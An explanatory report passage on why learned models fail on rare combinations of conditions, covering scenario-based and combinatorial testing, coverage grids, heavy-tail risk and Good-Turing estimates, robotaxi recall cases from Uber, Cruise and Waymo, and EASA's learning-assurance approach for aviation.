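Chen and colleagues point out that reading an X-ray of a six-fingered hand takes the same skill as counting the legs of a five-legged dog, and that people often use medical imaging and factory inspection precisely to find what is unusual. *Seeing What Is Actually There* includes both medical and industrial pictures. On the medical pictures, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 60.8 percent to 31.5 percent when the picture departed from the norm, and two thirds of its answers described the normal case. On the industrial pictures, it did better with the altered versions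 (85.1 percent) than with the unaltered ones (72.6 percent), so the weakness doesn't appear everywhere.

### Whether scale removed the cause

Larger models and broader data have removed many of the failures that made shortcuts famous. If a model has learned from hundreds of millions of web images, its training data probably includes cows on beaches and shovels without snow. Broad data lowers k in the guarantee on disagreement between retrained models, where k is the most by which any kind of input is more common in operation than in training. A 2019 classifier's score on ImageNet-A is now a badly outdated description of what AI can recognise.

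The cause remains, however, because training still rewards any feature that lowers the average loss, and a larger dataset contains coincidences of its own. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that shortcut opportunities were not disappearing as datasets grew, and the later results on altered pictures support them. Dogs have four legs far more reliably than waterbirds appear near water, so a model that recalls the number is right about nearly every real photograph, and training does little to make it count.

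It is unclear whether larger models make fewer errors of this kind. Among the older open models that Vo and colleagues tested, the larger Pixtral gave the usual answer 72 percent of the time and the smaller one 59 percent, which suggests that knowing more can make a model rely less on the picture. Alzahrani and colleagues found that larger models did better in most of the newer open families. But both closed models, which are presumably larger still, did worse than the best open ones.

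Some researchers think the models are often capable of the right answer. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) reports that the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose by 15 to 22 points when three models had eight attempts at each question. Some of that rise would come from luck, since a model that varies its answers will sometimes guess right. Vo and colleagues got a smaller gain from five attempts and found that their models mostly repeated the same mistake.

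Targeted training helps, but only narrowly. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports training two small models on simple computer-drawn animals with various numbers of legs. On altered pictures of animals, one model's score rose from 0 to as much as 34.6 percent. The gains on other altered objects were smaller and less consistent. The models learned to check legs more carefully, but not to check pictures in general. Similarly, KataGo learned to defend against one shape of ring and then lost to the next one.

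Scale seems to have moved these failures to rarer combinations without removing their cause. This makes models safer, because a shortcut does harm only when features that usually occur together do not. If that happens in one image in 100,000 instead of one in 20, the model makes 5,000 times fewer errors from the shortcut.

It also makes the remaining errors harder to find, because a random test set may well contain none of these rare images, even though a fleet of cars that passes a million scenes a day would encounter about ten of them. Developers can look for such errors using pairs of pictures that differ in one feature, as Alzahrani and colleagues did, but only for coincidences they have already thought of.

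## Counting the combinations inside an operating domain

Developers can list the conditions inside the operating domain and test combinations of them, instead of waiting for rare combinations to occur on the road. The car industry turned to this approach, called scenario-based testing, because test driving takes too long. Kalra and Paddock conclude in *Driving to Safety* that automated vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries.

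### From a sentence to a test

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, define three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as a car following a truck around a curve in the right lane of a two-lane motorway. A logical scenario describes the same situation using parameters with ranges, in this case lane width, curve radius and the position of each vehicle. It can also specify how likely each value is and add conditions, such as the truck being ahead of the car. A concrete scenario has one value for every parameter. Engineers can turn it into a runnable test by adding the behaviour they expect from the car.

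The word "truck" alone could need parameters for size, weight and engine power, and somebody has to decide which of them matter. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) calls the mismatch between a domain's description in words and its description in parameters a major source of gaps in specifications.

Engineers also have to choose which values to include, since a continuous range contains infinitely many. Menzel and colleagues mention a proposal to use equivalence classes and boundary values, as testers do for code, but note that the proposal lacks a way to determine meaningful test coverage. A learned model has no code branches to justify such classes, so the classes rest on the engineers' judgment.

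The German project PEGASUS set out to develop a scenario-based procedure for approving automated cars. It began in January 2016 with 17 partners, as TaaS News reported in *Daimler tests automated driving as a part of the PEGASUS project*. Its example was a motorway chauffeur, a system that drives while the person at the wheel does something else but may ask that person to take over. According to *Identifying Scenarios in Field Data to Enable Validation of Highly Automated Driving* (2022), the reason for the project was that proving by distance driven that such a car is at least twice as safe as a human driver would take at least 6.62 billion km.

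An international standard for automated driving on limited-access highways followed in November 2022. Under ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), engineers set a safety target, define the range of relevant scenarios, look for the critical ones and test them. Japan proposed the standard, and its economy ministry, METI, says in *New International Standard Issued for the Scenario-Based Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022) that the method derives scenarios "without omission". The method sorts everything that could cause danger under three headings: recognising, judging and operating.

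That claim is too strong for a car with learned components. The standard's scenario analysis considers general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view. It leaves out the possibility that a machine-learning algorithm will misclassify an object, which ISO assigns to a separate analysis of the system itself. Regulators can therefore reuse the same scenarios for different cars, but even a complete set of scenarios would not cover what is new to a particular model.

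### A count for one small system

Suppose engineers describe motorway driving with 20 parameters and allow five values for each. The number of concrete scenarios is

5^20 ≈ 9.5 × 10^13

A simulator running 1,000 combinations a second would need about 3,000 years to get through them all. Using ten values for each parameter instead of five would give about a million times as many combinations.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) counts the combinations for a much smaller domain. The paper, by engineers at the German Aerospace Center, studies VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft by changing their vertical speed. Europe's aviation regulator expects test data to cover the whole ODD of such a system. To check this, the paper proposes dividing the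 range of each variable into bins and counting a combination of bins as covered if at least one test falls inside it.

| Variable | Range | Bins | Bins after simplifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft's relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
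| Previous advice to the pilot | 9 possibilities | 9 | 1 |
| Combinations | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

Stefani and colleagues put all previous advice into one bin because the advice does not describe the encounter's geometry. They did the same with the other aircraft's vertical speed because that aircraft flew level in all their scenarios. These two steps removed 99.7 percent of the combinations.

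They then excluded encounters that could not end in a near collision. A near collision requires the aircraft to come within 100 ft of each other vertically. With τ seconds left, the largest altitude difference that still allows this is

h_max = 100 + 3,200 × τ/60 feet

up to the 1,500 ft limit of the domain. With 10 seconds left, h_max is 633 ft, so the count can leave out larger differences. Stefani and colleagues also excluded encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. That left 76,416 combinations.

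For test data they used 1.97 million rows from their earlier simulations. These covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations in the larger grid, or 3.36 percent, and 2,001 of the 76,416 in the smaller one, or 2.62 percent. Each combination covered in the larger grid had about 300 rows on average, so most of the data repeated the same situations. The earlier simulations were not designed for coverage, and the low figures do not mean that full coverage is impossible. The method lists every missing combination, and a simulator could run the 74,415 missing from the smaller grid.

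The reductions deserve more scrutiny than the percentages. The altitude limit is sound whatever the system advises, because the aircraft cannot close the gap in time. Excluding aircraft that are moving apart is less sound. If a pilot is descending safely below another aircraft and the system wrongly advises a climb, that advice could create the danger, and this grid would not require a test for it. Similarly, the grid counts a combination as covered for all nine kinds of previous advice once it has been tested with one, although the previous advice is one of the system's inputs.

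Stefani and colleagues point out that covering a combination shows only that someone tested it, not that the system behaves correctly throughout it. For a network with so few inputs, engineers can sometimes prove a property over a whole region. The paper also distinguishes coverage of the inputs from coverage of the learned representation, the numbers the network computes internally. These numbers may be nearly the same for two situations that differ in ways that matter to a pilot, or quite different for two neighbouring points in one bin. Covering every combination in the grid would not reveal either problem.

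### Covering pairs and triples

Testers can skip most of the combinations if each failure depends on only a few parameters. A t-way covering array is a list of tests in which every combination of values of any t parameters appears at least once. The list can be short because one test of 20 parameters covers 190 pairs of values.

The size of the list has simple limits. With five values per parameter, any t parameters have 5^t combinations, so at least that many tests are necessary. There is also always a next test that covers at least 1/5^t of the combinations still missing, since a random test would do so on average. If M is the number of combinations to cover, a tester who keeps choosing such tests will finish after about

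ln M / −ln(1 − 1/5^t)

tests. The table applies this to the 20 parameters above.

| Parameters covered together | Combinations to cover | Fewest possible tests | Tests that are certainly enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,750 | 25 | about 210 |
| 3 | 142,500 | 125 | about 1,500 |
| 4 | 3,028,125 | 625 | about 9,300 |
| 6 | 605,625,000 | 15,625 | about 316,000 |
| All 20 | 9.5 × 10^13 | 9.5 × 10^13 | 9.5 × 10^13 |

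A simulator can achieve even six-way coverage, and there is good evidence that this would be enough for conventional software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004) that combinations of relatively few conditions caused the failures they examined in a variety of domains. According to *Our Research Program*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, later work extended this to thousands of failure reports, and all or nearly all the failures involved six variables or fewer. Kuhn describes in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* a medical device that failed when the altitude adjustment was zero and the flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. Neither setting caused the failure alone, but testing every pair of settings would have found it.

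It is much less clear that most failures in learned models involve only a few factors. Programmers write decisions with a few conditions, so a mistake in a decision usually involves only those conditions, whereas a neural network combines many inputs in every layer. *TestifAI* (2026) describes the idea that most failures involve few factors as an assumption of the method, which researchers have carried over to deep learning.

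Some failures of learned models probably do fit the assumption. A lane model that relies on roadworks trucks fails when there is a truck and an open lane, and pairwise testing would expose this if the testers had listed both. *Proceedings of workshop on Edge cases* (Kalisvaart, Svanberg and colleagues, 2021) gives some reason for caution. It reports a German analysis of more than 12,000 road accidents, most of which had at least four contributing factors and about 55 percent of which had between four and seven. But these were human drivers, and a factor that contributed to a crash may not have been necessary for it.

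A second difficulty, which increasing t does not remove, is that a single combination can include many different inputs. Kuhn and colleagues limit their claim that such testing is effectively exhaustive to variables with a small set of discrete values. In a program with such inputs, the same values normally give the same result, so one test per combination is enough. But a camera model can receive countless different images of a cyclist on a wet road at night. If it misses the cyclist in 5 percent of them, a single test will pass 95 percent of the time. It would take 59 independent tests of that combination to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

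The guarantee also depends on how testers divide the conditions into factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) explains for models that answer questions about images. Suppose a tester has 20 altered images and 20 altered questions. Covering every pair takes 400 tests. If the tester instead describes each alteration by one of four types and one of five strengths, 25 tests cover every pair of values for these factors. Both plans have full pairwise coverage, but the second skips 375 of the 400 combinations of image and question.

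Researchers have adapted the method to learned models. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* describes a technique that builds composite images containing chosen combinations of objects, then checks whether a classifier names every object. Another technique divides a compressed numerical description of the images into regions and covers combinations of those regions. Testers then have to name fewer features themselves, but the combinations still depend on which features the compressed description captures.

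### Smaller domains and faster simulation

Stefani and colleagues describe another remedy, proposed by Schäfer and Cichon, which divides an ODD into micro-ODDs small enough for engineers to argue that each one is complete. The method treats objects as generic volumes, so engineers do not have to list every kind of object that might lie on a road. This could work well for software that plans a path around obstacles, because a sofa and a fallen crate of the same size need much the same detour. It helps less with a camera model, which has to detect the sofa from its appearance before the system can treat it as a volume.

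Simulation can also make rare events common and then correct for having done so. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once in 100,000 encounters with other cars, and the automated car crashes in 1 percent of cut-ins and at no other time. The crash rate is one in 10 million encounters, so ordinary simulation would need a billion encounters to produce about 100 crashes. If the simulator makes half of the encounters cut-ins, 20,000 are enough. Cut-ins are now 50,000 times too common, so the tester divides the observed crash rate by 50,000:

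(100 / 20,000) / 50,000 = 1 / 10,000,000

This technique, importance sampling, gives the same answer with 50,000 times fewer encounters. In practice, the gain depends on how well the simulator finds dangerous events. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), tested a complete driving system, including its learned perception, and reported speed-ups of 2 to 20 times over ordinary simulation. Feng, Liu and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), trained the surrounding simulated cars to choose dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments and reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

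The correction needs the true frequency of the event. If cut-ins are three times as common as the tester believes, the real crash rate is three times the estimate. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) say in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* that current models often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates, largely because the models represent rare behaviour badly, and they propose a better formula for that behaviour. But no correction can account for an event that the simulator never generates.

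### Parameters that nobody named

A grid contains only the parameters that someone put into it. Suppose engineers test all 9.5 × 10^13 combinations of 20 parameters with five values each, then discover that a 21st parameter, also with five values, matters. If their simulator held that parameter at one value throughout, their coverage falls from 100 to 20 percent, even though the tests and the car haven't changed.

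Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, describes two scenes made up of ordinary things. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign, and the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. In the other, a construction worker is holding the pole, and the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A grid with entries for a person, a pole and a stop sign puts both scenes in the same cell. As Koopman explains in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the important difference is whether the pole is fixed in the ground, and engineers would have to think of that before they could test it.

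Engineers disagree about how well analysis can anticipate edge cases. At the workshop that Kalisvaart and colleagues describe, Christian Neurohr of the German institute OFFIS argued that the phenomena that make traffic dangerous form a limited and manageable set, and that edge cases are combinations of them. Others regarded edge cases as unforeseen by definition, so that only monitoring on the road would find them. Participants also noted that retraining the perception system changes which scenarios are difficult, so a catalogue of hard cases for last year's model may miss some of this year's, even if traffic is the same. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, similarly object that industry safety standards emphasise specifically identified hazards, while driverless cars operate in an open world.

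### The heavy tail

Koopman's heavy-tail argument is that missing a few rare parameters could leave out most of the total risk. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. In both, its developers test it for a billion miles and fix every problem they see.

In the first world there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The car encounters each kind about ten times during the test, and with luck the developers fix them all. In the second world there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. The car encounters only about 1 percent of them during the test. After the developers fix those, the car averages 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million.

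The two cars would have had the same test record, about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. So developers can tell little about how many failures remain from the number they have found and fixed, unless they also know how the failures were spread across kinds. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving and fixing each failure that occurs.

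Koopman's arithmetic is correct, but it does not show which world we live in, and the 2018 slides have a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". His calculation for the second world also assumes that each repair helps with only one kind of surprise. A learned model may do better, since training on one unusual vehicle can improve its handling of others, but training on animals with extra legs produced only narrow gains. Koopman is firmer in the more recent article, where he thinks it unlikely that anyone will solve the heavy-tail training problem in the foreseeable future and says companies already compensate by having people assist the cars remotely.

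### Estimating how much remains unseen

Developers can partly tell the two worlds apart from their own records. Suppose a fleet has logged n surprises and sorted them into kinds, and f₁ of those kinds have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next surprise will be of a new kind is

f₁ / n

I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the idea while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). If one surprise is removed at random from the log, its kind is missing from the rest only if it had occurred once, which has probability f₁/n. The next surprise on the road is another draw from the same source, so the chance that its kind is missing from the log is nearly the same. The two chances differ slightly because the full log is one entry longer, and *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*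 (2017) notes that the resulting bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

The estimate separates Koopman's two worlds clearly.

| After a billion miles | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises logged | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | almost certainly all 100 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | almost certainly none | about 990 |
| Estimated chance that the next surprise is a new kind | near 0 | about 99% |

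A real log would probably fall between them. Suppose a fleet records 10,000 unexpected stops, and engineers sort them into 300 causes, 120 of which occurred once. The estimated chance that the next stop has a new cause is 120/10,000, or 1.2 percent. If the fleet has 500 such stops a day, about six a day should come from causes not yet in the log. Unlike a grid, this calculation does not require anyone to name the missing causes.

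The estimate depends on what people count as the same kind. If the engineers split "object on the road" into kinds such as mattresses and ladders, the number of causes seen once might rise from 120 to 900, and the estimate would rise to 9 percent with no change in the traffic. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found a similar effect in recordings of people's movements. Describing each recording by activity alone gave 14 kinds. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The share of the data in kinds with few examples also rose.

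Pal and colleagues also report that, with still finer descriptions, about 95 percent of the data fell into kinds with fewer than five examples. They found the same figure for hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and they see this as a sign of a general property of machine learning. The evidence for that is thin, because the hospital sample had only 275 admissions, and with detailed diagnosis codes most kinds were bound to have few examples. A model may also do well on a kind with only three examples if that kind resembles a common one.

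The estimate also applies only to the conditions in which the log was recorded. If a fleet moves to a new city or starts driving on freeways, an estimate from its old log could put the chance of a new kind of surprise far too low. A log also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. If a car drives past a closed-lane sign without stopping and nothing happens, the log may have no entry for it.

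## Robotaxi failures inside the declared operating domain

Driverless fleets have already encountered some of the rare situations that testers worry about, and public recall reports describe several of them. A US company that finds a safety defect in its driving software must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The recall that follows is usually a software update, and the company keeps the cars.

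These reports describe what the cars did more clearly than why they did it. Waymo left the federal form's space for the cause of the defect empty in its filings on school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones, though its descriptions of the defects contain some explanation. An error can begin when the software misperceives an object, mispredicts how the object will move, or detects the objects in a scene but misinterprets what they mean together. The software can also do what its designers intended when the intention was wrong. Either a learned model or hand-written code could be responsible for any of the first three.

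### Objects and their motion

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit, and the car was travelling below the speed limit on an established test route. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and that the software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle.

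The changes of label did more harm than a single wrong label might have. Uber's engineers had designed the software to predict an object's path from its earlier positions, but to discard those positions whenever the label changed, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that Herzberg was crossing the road. They had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and had added a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The software's misperception of Herzberg started the sequence, but the design choices and the driver's distraction allowed it to end in her death. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

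In the next two cases, the cars detected the other vehicle but mispredicted its motion. In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's recall report, the rear section of the bus had blocked the car's view of the front section. The software kept predicting the movement of the whole bus from the front section, which it could no longer see, and braked too late. Cruise updated the software in 300 cars.

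That December, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across two lanes. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo said in its recall report that the software had mispredicted the pickup's motion because the two trucks were facing different directions. The company updated 444 cars.

Neither crash caused injuries, and the companies did not suggest that their cars had left their operating domains. City streets contain buses and tow trucks, and no ordinary list of operating conditions includes the angle of a towed vehicle. Companies usually predict traffic with learned models, and Waymo's researchers have published several, so a learned component was probably at fault in both crashes, although the companies did not state this in the recall reports.

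The second collision with the pickup also matters when counting failures, because cars in a fleet run the same software, and a scene that causes one car to fail may well cause the next one to fail too. Two human drivers are less likely to make the same mistake minutes apart.

### School buses before the fix

US drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Starting in September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed down for such buses but then drove on too early.

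Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, this feature did not cause cars to move off while waiting for a school bus until a software release dated 20 August changed how they predict what other road users intend to do. After that release, the software sometimes treated a waiting car as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to get out of the way.

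The failure combined a wrong prediction of motion with a priority set by hand. As with the guidance unit on Ariane 5, an old part of the system had started to receive inputs that its designers hadn't planned for. The streets and buses hadn't changed; the change came from another part of the car's own software. An operating envelope describes only the world outside the car, so it couldn't have been used to detect this change. Waymo doesn't say whether the new prediction method was learned.

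The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the defect and reported no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November it updated all 3,067 affected driving systems so that a car no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. On 2 December its safety board decided to issue a formal recall, after reviewing how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

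### School buses after the fix

NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 6 November 2026 because most of the incidents reported to it happened after 17 November 2025, by which time every car had the fix. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

That does not prove the fix failed, because the two periods have very different lengths. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, while the following year contained about eight months of school. If, say, 40 incidents came before the fix and 60 after it, the rate would have fallen from 20 a month to 7 or 8, even without adjusting for any growth in the fleet.

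Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*), which complicates this more favourable reading. If the incidents also stopped then, all 60 would fall within about four months of school, or about 15 a month. The November update would then have had little effect, and some later change would account for most of the improvement. NHTSA's notice gives no total and no dates, so outsiders can't yet tell which account is more accurate.

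Local counts also do not show whether the software update worked. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office, cites 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented by late November 2025. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of the 19 came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo reassured the district about software updates. The update did not reach every car until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars still running the old software.

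NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on East Oltorf Street in Austin one morning in January 2026. It happened in daylight and clear weather, on a dry road with a 35 mph speed limit. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. It then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

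This failure differed from the one that led to Waymo's recall. Nothing in the preliminary account suggests that the car was trying to get out of the bus's way. It stopped correctly, then prompted a person in Michigan to confirm what it had detected, and the person misread the scene. The prompt suggests that the software had low confidence in its reading of the signals. Engineers would want a system to request help when its model meets an input it can't handle reliably, but this safeguard failed because the person's answer was wrong. Five human drivers at the scene also passed the bus, so they did no better than the person in Michigan. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

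NHTSA is separately investigating a collision that same month in which a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The agency's opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), lists one injury. The incident doesn't appear to have involved a school bus, according to Education Week (2026).

### A power cut and a flooded road

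On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Some Waymo cars stopped in the road, including one pictured in Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. The cars were on city streets in their approved area, and Waymo's declaration of their operating domain does not list the electricity supply.

Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. By the company's count, the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that some answers came late. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

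In this account, which comes from the company and not from a regulator, the main problem was a procedure designed for a smaller fleet. Suppose each of 1,000 cars normally needs one minute of help every five hours, which keeps three or four remote workers busy on average. If a power cut makes each car request that help every 20 minutes, the fleet needs 50 workers. The fleet could therefore block a street even if each car handled a dark signal well in a test.

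The flooded road is another case in which detecting the hazard was not enough. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that Waymo filed with NHTSA. Perception seems to have worked well enough to flag the water, and the error was in the response. Waymo doesn't state in the report whether a written rule or a learned planner chose that response.

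The same day, Waymo "modified the approved scope of operation", using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might reach a flooded, higher-speed road. Since Waymo excluded these conditions only afterwards, the car was presumably inside its declared domain when it drove into the water. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems.

### Closed freeway lanes

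Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. Within a year its cars had entered closed lanes or construction zones at least 24 times. The first 13 cases in the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The other 11 come from the November recall documents, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

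| Date in 2026 | What happened | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | One case of a car passing a ramp-closure sign in Phoenix | Waymo began a review on 20 April |
| 19 April | Five more cases in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars entered lanes under construction in the Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, sent out new software from 16 June and resumed freeway trips from 25 June |
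| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cases of cars in closed lanes | Waymo changed the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes closed with cones | California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide |

The Phoenix cases are the clearest examples of a misread scene. Waymo wrote that the cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" into construction zones that road authorities had planned in advance. Learned models typically handle sign recognition, so these cases are the best evidence in these filings of a failure in a learned component. They aren't proof, because the report doesn't identify which part of the system missed the signs.

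In the Bay Area, the cars drove between the cones that marked the closure. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger who remembered the car "freaking out" as it approached a point where several lanes merged. Waymo said the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. If the priority was wrong, the software may have recognised the closure but still driven into it to avoid something else. The wrong priority could come from a hand-made design choice, while the failure to recognise the zone could come from a gap in what a model had learned. Waymo's wording leaves both possibilities open.

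Waymo's June software improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them higher against other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures ahead of time and give remote workers more ways to help a car that had entered one. The recall covered 3,871 driving systems, and all driverless cars had the new software by 29 June.

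Waymo's cars were again entering closed lanes in October. On 6 November, Waymo changed its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the November recall report quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). That wording suggests the change was meant to keep the cars away from closures more than to improve how they interpret them. The incident near Burlingame happened three days after the change.

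In another incident that week, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across all lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. Rivers describes a Waymo car trying to pass and briefly driving onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. The California DMV cited both incidents when it restricted Waymo's permit. KQED reports that the DMV also noted that they happened after earlier restrictions and corrective actions, and that it will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that it has effectively corrected the problem.

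On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The closed-lane recall had no software remedy by the end of the month, so the interim remedy was to keep the vehicles off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane cases.

### Police hand signals

The second November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal reported that the Waymo car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

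A human driver who has seen an officer signal "stop" will normally keep waiting when a truck passes between them. It is not clear from the published account whether the car misread the scene or failed to retain the instruction. The fault could lie in a learned model or in a rule about how long an instruction remains valid. Cruise's car also went wrong after it lost sight of the front of a bus, and Uber's software discarded the positions where it had already seen Herzberg. In all three cases, the outcome depended on how the software used something it had seen earlier. An operating envelope usually describes the conditions at a given moment, such as rain or a type of road, and does not cover what was visible a few seconds earlier, such as an officer now hidden by a truck.

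### Changing the software or shrinking the domain

After most of these failures, the company changed the software, shrank the operating domain, or both. The software changes probably included retraining models on examples of the scenes the cars had handled badly, which is the usual way to improve recognition. The filings refer only to "software updates", so some of the changes may have been new rules or maps instead. The school-bus fix, for example, seems to have been a change of priorities.

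A software fix helps only if engineers have found the right cause. The January incident in Austin shows how the same failure, passing a stopped school bus, can recur for a different reason after a fix that may have worked as intended. The repeated failures on freeways are harder to explain this way. Waymo's June software was supposed to recognize construction zones better, but the November recall report again describes cars "improperly recognizing" closed lanes. These repeats resemble KataGo's losses to new versions of the ring attack, but they may have another explanation, such as a bigger fleet passing many more closures.

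Waymo resumed freeway trips nine days after it began sending out the June software, and real closures could not have told it much in that time. Suppose a car wrongly enters one closure in every 200 it meets. Engineers would need about 600 clean encounters before they could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was lower than that. The encounters would also have to be independent, and cars in a fleet that pass the same cones on the same night are not. At least 15 of the 24 cases in the table happened on just three dates. Ten cars that pass one closure safely are therefore much weaker evidence than one car that passes ten different closures. (Waymo could also have tested the software in simulation and on closed courses, where it can set up as many closures as it likes, but only of the kinds its engineers think of.)

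Shrinking the domain works even when nobody knows which component failed. A car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane, whether the fault is in a learned model, a map or a rule. This is why Waymo could respond to the flooded road on the same day, before it had a final remedy. The Austin school district sought a similar restriction when it asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when students travel to and from school. In her November 2025 email, Topka asked whether the company had done so or planned to. Education Week reports that the district was still making the request in January.

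Each restriction takes away some of the service and lasts only until someone decides that the cars are ready to return. Waymo restricted freeway driving in April and again in May, and cars entered closed lanes after each return. A restriction also has to use a condition that the company can list and check in advance, such as freeways, flood-prone roads or school hours. An officer can start directing traffic at any intersection at any time, so no restriction short of suspending the service would reliably avoid hand signals.

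## Aviation's data requirements for machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants detailed evidence about a learned model before it flies, whereas robotaxi companies have often narrowed their operating domains after something went wrong. EASA described that evidence in a March 2024 concept paper, which guides developers until binding rules exist. The paper covers systems that assist a person and those that act under a person's oversight.

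Because nobody can trace fitted parameters back to written requirements, EASA proposes "learning assurance" for the learned parts. The developer plans and documents steps to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. It must also show that the finished component meets its requirements, generalizes to data it has not seen, and is robust. EASA concedes that current technology may not yet be able to meet some of these objectives.

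### The W-shaped process

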